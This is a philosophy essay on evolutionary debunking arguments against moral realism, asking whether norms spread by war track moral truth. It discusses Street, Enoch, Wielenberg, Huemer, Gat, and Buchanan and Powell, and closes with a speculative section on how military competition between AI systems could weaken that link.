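The other option is to say that natural selection tracked moral truth. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. A predator may eat an animal that fails to notice it, but it is unclear what would happen to an animal that failed to notice a moral truth. A simpler explanation is that parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and more of those children survived. That explanation works whether the thought is true or false. It also covers beliefs that many people reject on reflection,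 such as the belief that outsiders deserve worse treatment. Street suggests that this belief spread because it directed help towards relatives and people likely to help in return. Realists who reject the belief cannot say that it spread because it was true.

Some realists identify moral facts with natural facts, such as facts about what keeps people healthy, and these can affect survival. Street replies that these realists still have to explain how evolution led people to pick out the right natural facts.

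### Norms that spread by war

Street writes that a similar argument could apply to any extensive influence on our values, provided there is a better scientific explanation of its effects than that it tracked the truth.

War may have shaped too little of our morality to meet the condition on extent. If Ferguson is right that early people seldom fought, war explains few of our basic moral feelings, so a debunking argument about war would not undermine most of them. It would still cast doubt on particular norms that spread through conquest.

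The condition on explanation is easier to meet. An army whose soldiers believe that deserters deserve death may have fewer deserters and win more battles, whether or not the belief is true. In the models of Bowles and of Turchin and colleagues, traits spread according to how much they help in war, so the models would be the same if the moral belief behind a trait were false.

If a norm's effect on desertion fully explains why it spread, its spread gives us no reason to think that deserters deserve death. This argument does not require asking whether the norm would have spread even if it were false. Some realists say that question makes no sense because they think basic moral truths, like those of arithmetic, could not have been different.

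Factual mistakes do put a side at a disadvantage in war, and some bad moral beliefs rest on them. Nazi doctrine made false claims about the abilities of Jews and Slavs. Germany drove out Jewish physicists, some of whom later helped build the American atomic bomb, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to collapse within months. To this extent, war can favour truer beliefs. But a conqueror can enslave people without being wrong about their abilities. Wealthy Romans admired Greek learning and used enslaved Greeks as tutors.

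### If survival is good

Moral realists can accept that natural selection did not respond to moral truth and still deny that true moral beliefs would be a coincidence. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, calls his explanation a pre-established harmony. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) summarises it, selection favours creatures that value survival, and survival is good, so creatures shaped by selection tend to value something good. Philosophers call this a third-factor reply because survival links the beliefs to the truth, although neither causes the other.

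Erik Wielenberg made a related argument about rights in 2010. Anyone who can believe they have rights must have certain mental abilities, and he thinks those abilities give a person rights. Anyone who believes they have rights is therefore correct, however they came to believe it.

*Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, a critical summary from Moral Apologetics, objects that Wielenberg assumes both that rights exist and that they depend on these abilities. A sceptic could say that evolution gave us those assumptions too. Enoch's premise that survival is good is open to the same objection. Koon (2021) discusses evidence that the moral sense evolved chiefly to promote cooperation. If it did, it would seem to be luck that our moral beliefs also match truths that hold independently of us. A third-factor reply can explain the match without luck only by assuming that cooperation is good.

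Realists have a reasonable answer to the charge of circularity. Nobody can check whether eyesight is reliable without relying on the senses at some point, yet we accept that accurate eyesight helped our ancestors survive. Realists can say they are entitled to rely on some moral beliefs in the same way.

Still, the third-factor reply would protect almost any value that selection favoured. Street imagines that humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father. A philosopher among these creatures could assume that killing a rival's offspring is good and conclude that evolution had led them to the truth. A realist would say that their assumption is false and ours is true. That may be right, but our ancestors' survival does not help show it, since theirs survived too. The third-factor reply makes it reasonable to keep a moral belief one already has good reason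 to hold. Winning a war counts in a norm's favour only for someone who already accepts that what the norm promotes is good.

### Comrades and the enemy's children

If survival and cooperation are good, then the norm "do not betray your comrades" is at least roughly right. It helps a group win, and it also helps the group's members, who can sleep while someone else keeps watch. On that assumption, war has spread the norm for a reason connected with what makes it right.

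Even this norm can go too far. In 1968 the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between Vietnamese villagers and the American soldiers who were massacring civilians at My Lai, and some Americans treated him as a traitor. A group that wants to win may prefer loyalty so strong that nobody interferes with or reports a comrade's crimes, so war could easily spread that version of the norm instead.

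The norm "the enemy's children count for less" may help a group win just as well, for example by making its members more willing to bomb a city or clear land for settlement. Suppose each norm saves 10 lives in the group that follows it, but the norm about children also leads to 50 enemy deaths. Competition between groups favours the norm about children at least as much as the one about comrades, because the enemy's deaths do not weaken the winner. But if everyone's survival is good, the norm about children does far more harm than good. Enoch's premise therefore counts against this norm, even though selection favoured it.

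Parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, which Street includes among the most widely held moral judgements, but this does not by itself justify even a milder version of the norm. A father who feeds his own child first need not think that another child's life is worth less, let alone that he may take it. When mercy benefits the victors, they have a reason to spare some outsiders, but this does not protect people whose deaths would cause the victors no loss.

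Realists therefore need another argument for outsiders' rights, and Wielenberg's premise suggests one. If mental abilities give people rights, enemies have rights too, because they have the same abilities. Young children do not have all of these abilities yet, so the argument would need to include those they will develop. It is a good argument, but soldiers could accept it without becoming more likely to win, so war does not particularly help it spread.

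Kahane (2011) argues in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that it is hard to debunk only some evaluative beliefs by appealing to their origins, because a similar argument threatens all of them. This is a problem for using the origins of these norms to debunk the one about enemy children while keeping the one about comrades. We could instead separate the two norms because one helps people and the other gets children killed. That reason seems right to me, but it doesn't depend on the history of either norm.

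### What antirealists can say

Kahane also points out that debunking arguments assume that moral truth is objective. If it is not, there is no independent truth that beliefs shaped by war could fail to match. Street gives the example of a constructivist view, on which a judgement about a person's reasons is true if that person would still accept it after testing all their values against one another. On this view, someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if they would no longer accept that belief after such testing.

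A militarist whose values are perfectly consistent is a problem for constructivism. A realist can say that he is wrong about the enemy's children, but a constructivist may have to say that he has made no mistake. If militarists conquered the world and raised every child to think as they did, constructivism implies that their victory would help determine what was morally true for the next generation. Many people find that hard to accept. Realists avoid this result, but they have to explain how anyone in such a world could discover the moral truth.

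### Were history's winners better?

Immanuel Kant thought war could lead to justice, but he did not claim that the better side wins. In *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim* (1784), he described people's "unsocial sociability", their tendency to seek each other's company and then quarrel. He compared people to trees in a forest, which grow straight because they compete for light. He expected wars, and the burden of constantly preparing for them, to drive states into a federation under common laws, a step they could have taken through reason without so much suffering.

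Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that victory does not decide what is right. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second, much as he might have expected. But war-weary governments have most reason to make peace with those who can hurt them. France, for example, helped found the United Nations in 1945 and was fighting to keep Indochina a year later.

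Huemer (2016), in *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics*, argues that liberal values have spread because they are objectively correct. He defines liberal values as the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to needless violence and coercion. Aristotle approved of wars to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

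Huemer argues that genes cannot explain changes this fast, such as the shift in American attitudes to segregation within decades. He also doubts that separate cultural causes would have pushed so many countries in the same direction on slavery, torture, war and women's rights. His own explanation is that in each generation, a few people have slightly more accurate moral views than their neighbours. John Locke, for example, defended tolerance for other religions but not for atheists, and later reformers went further. Huemer thinks such reformers tend to be less biased and more influential than their opponents, so their views gradually win.

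He answers the objection that moral facts cannot cause beliefs by saying that mathematical facts cannot either, yet people know some mathematics. This answer will not persuade anyone who thinks mathematical knowledge needs a different explanation from moral knowledge.

Huemer attributes little moral progress to war. He thinks loyalty to one's own group spread because groups that taught it expanded at the expense of others, and he regards this loyalty as a bias that people have partly overcome. He also writes that Britain lost its empire because it had a conscience, not because it lacked the power to defend the empire. That is too generous to Britain, which the Second World War had left deep in debt.

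### The size of the United States

Liberal values may also have spread because liberal countries won wars for reasons unrelated to those values. In his 2007 essay *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers*, the historian Azar Gat argues that Germany and Japan lost the world wars because they were medium-sized countries with limited resources and the United States was enormous, not because their authoritarian capitalism was inherently weaker than democracy. He thinks the liberal democracies might well have lost without the United States. He treats Soviet communism separately because its economy was inefficient.

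If Gat is right, the two world wars are not independent tests of liberalism, because the same large country, the United States, tipped the balance in both. In the Second World War, the democracies also depended on the Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army and then imposed its own system on eastern Europe.

American power could also explain why several liberal changes arrived together, which Huemer thinks would otherwise be a coincidence. In 1946, American officials occupying Japan drafted a constitution that provided for democracy, gave women equal rights and renounced war.

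But Gat's argument does not address much of Huemer's evidence. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, long before the United States dominated world politics. The size of the United States may explain why a liberal country won, but not why so many people had become liberal. Its size was also partly connected to its values. Political freedom attracted immigrants, while the country gained much of its land by conquering Native Americans and Mexico.

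### When threats recede

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer another explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), where they argue that evolution gave people a flexible moral psychology. People become more hostile to outsiders when they see signs of danger from them, such as attack, disease or competition for scarce resources. When such threats recede, people can develop a more inclusive morality, though they also need suitable institutions and the habit of examining their moral beliefs.

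Huemer considers a simpler version of this idea, in which genes make people liberal when they are prosperous and secure. He sees no reason why selection would have favoured such genes, and he points out that rich aristocrats oppressed everyone else. Buchanan and Powell's version is less vulnerable to these objections. If war and peaceful contact both shaped human evolution, as Glowacki thinks, selection could have favoured this flexibility. Aristocrats could also be rich and still fear invasion or revolt, which might explain why their wealth didn't make them liberal.

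Hall and Kahn found that trauma among Syrian refugees was associated with lower altruism only towards rivals, which gives Buchanan and Powell's theory some support. The theory also fits moral setbacks under threat. The United States interned more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, and its interrogators waterboarded prisoners after the attacks of September 2001. Huemer can treat such cases as temporary interruptions. A better test would be a long period of danger in countries that had been both liberal and safe. Buchanan and Powell would expect morality in those countries to become less inclusive, whereas Huemer's theory predicts that it would eventually resume its liberal course.

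Realists can accept Buchanan and Powell's theory by saying that fear distorts moral judgement, much as threats might distort a judge's decision. Antirealists can accept it by saying that safety changes what people value. On either interpretation, a victory might make the winners more inclusive by making them safe, but it could have the same effect on many different winners, so it would not show that they had been right to fight.

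### From soldiers to machines

Military competition between AI systems could further weaken the connection between victory and moral truth. The comparison below is an inference from the arguments about human war, and the philosophers discussed above do not make it. The larger the advantage that true moral beliefs give an army, the more closely victory tracks moral truth.

| | Effect of AI on tracking | Main assumption |
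|---|---|---|
| Who bears the losses | Worse | Victory depends less on keeping people alive |
| Whether fighters must be willing | Worse | People are less willing to fight for unjust causes, but machines are not |
| Whether losers can retaliate | Better or worse | Cheap weapons help the defeated, while surveillance helps the victor |
| How many rivals remain | Worse | Only a few states can afford the best systems |
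| Whether humans are insiders or outsiders | Worse if outsiders | The winning side no longer needs people |

An army that wastes its soldiers' lives eventually runs short of soldiers, so norms that protect soldiers have an advantage. A third-factor reply needs this connection between survival and victory. An army of machines can lose thousands of drones without losing any people. That would be much better for its own people, but its victories would be weaker evidence of whether its norms were good for them. If AI systems had interests of their own, an army could ignore those too, as long as it could replace its losses.

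The need for willing soldiers gives moral beliefs a more direct influence on who wins. Suppose 95% of soldiers will fight for a just cause and 80% for an unjust one. If two equally large armies win in proportion to how many of their soldiers fight, the just side wins about 54% of the time. This advantage disappears if armies use machines that always obey. It may be small anyway, because German soldiers fought hard for a monstrous cause until 1945. Soldiers may also object more to their own danger than to injustice. In 1917, many French soldiers refused to make more hopeless attacks but were still willing to defend their trenches. Designers could make machines that refuse unjust orders, but those machines would follow the designers' idea of justice.

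The threat of retaliation gives victors a reason to treat outsiders as if they mattered. If the defeated could still build cheap drones or attack computer networks, this reason would be stronger, and the belief that outsiders matter might spread. But a victor would do just as well by believing that only dangerous outsiders matter. Success in war would therefore become better evidence of moral truth only if people extended their restraint to those who could not fight back. AI surveillance could instead let a victor disarm the defeated completely, which would remove even the selfish reason for restraint.

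Luck matters less when there are many rivals. If people who hold a belief have a 60% chance of winning each war, they would win most of 25 independent wars about 85% of the time, but they would lose a single war 40% of the time. If only two or three states could afford the strongest AI, one accident or one country's size might decide which values survived. After a final victory, no rival would be left to expose the winner's mistakes. More wars would help only if true beliefs already made winning more likely. Otherwise, more wars would select more reliably for whatever helped groups win, whether or not their beliefs were true.

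Whether states still need people to work or fight probably matters most. Kulveit and colleagues describe the danger that they won't. Military competition would then give a state no more reason to protect its own citizens than it now gives it to protect the enemy's children. If machines could replace only soldiers, a state would still have a military reason to look after its workers.

AI systems might also discover moral truths by reasoning. If Huemer is right that moral and mathematical knowledge come from the same general capacity, a system that is good at mathematics might also be good at ethics. Street would answer that a system trained on human writing starts with human values, including the mistaken ones, and can test them only against each other. Even if Huemer is right, an army could discard a system whose moral conclusions made it less useful in war.
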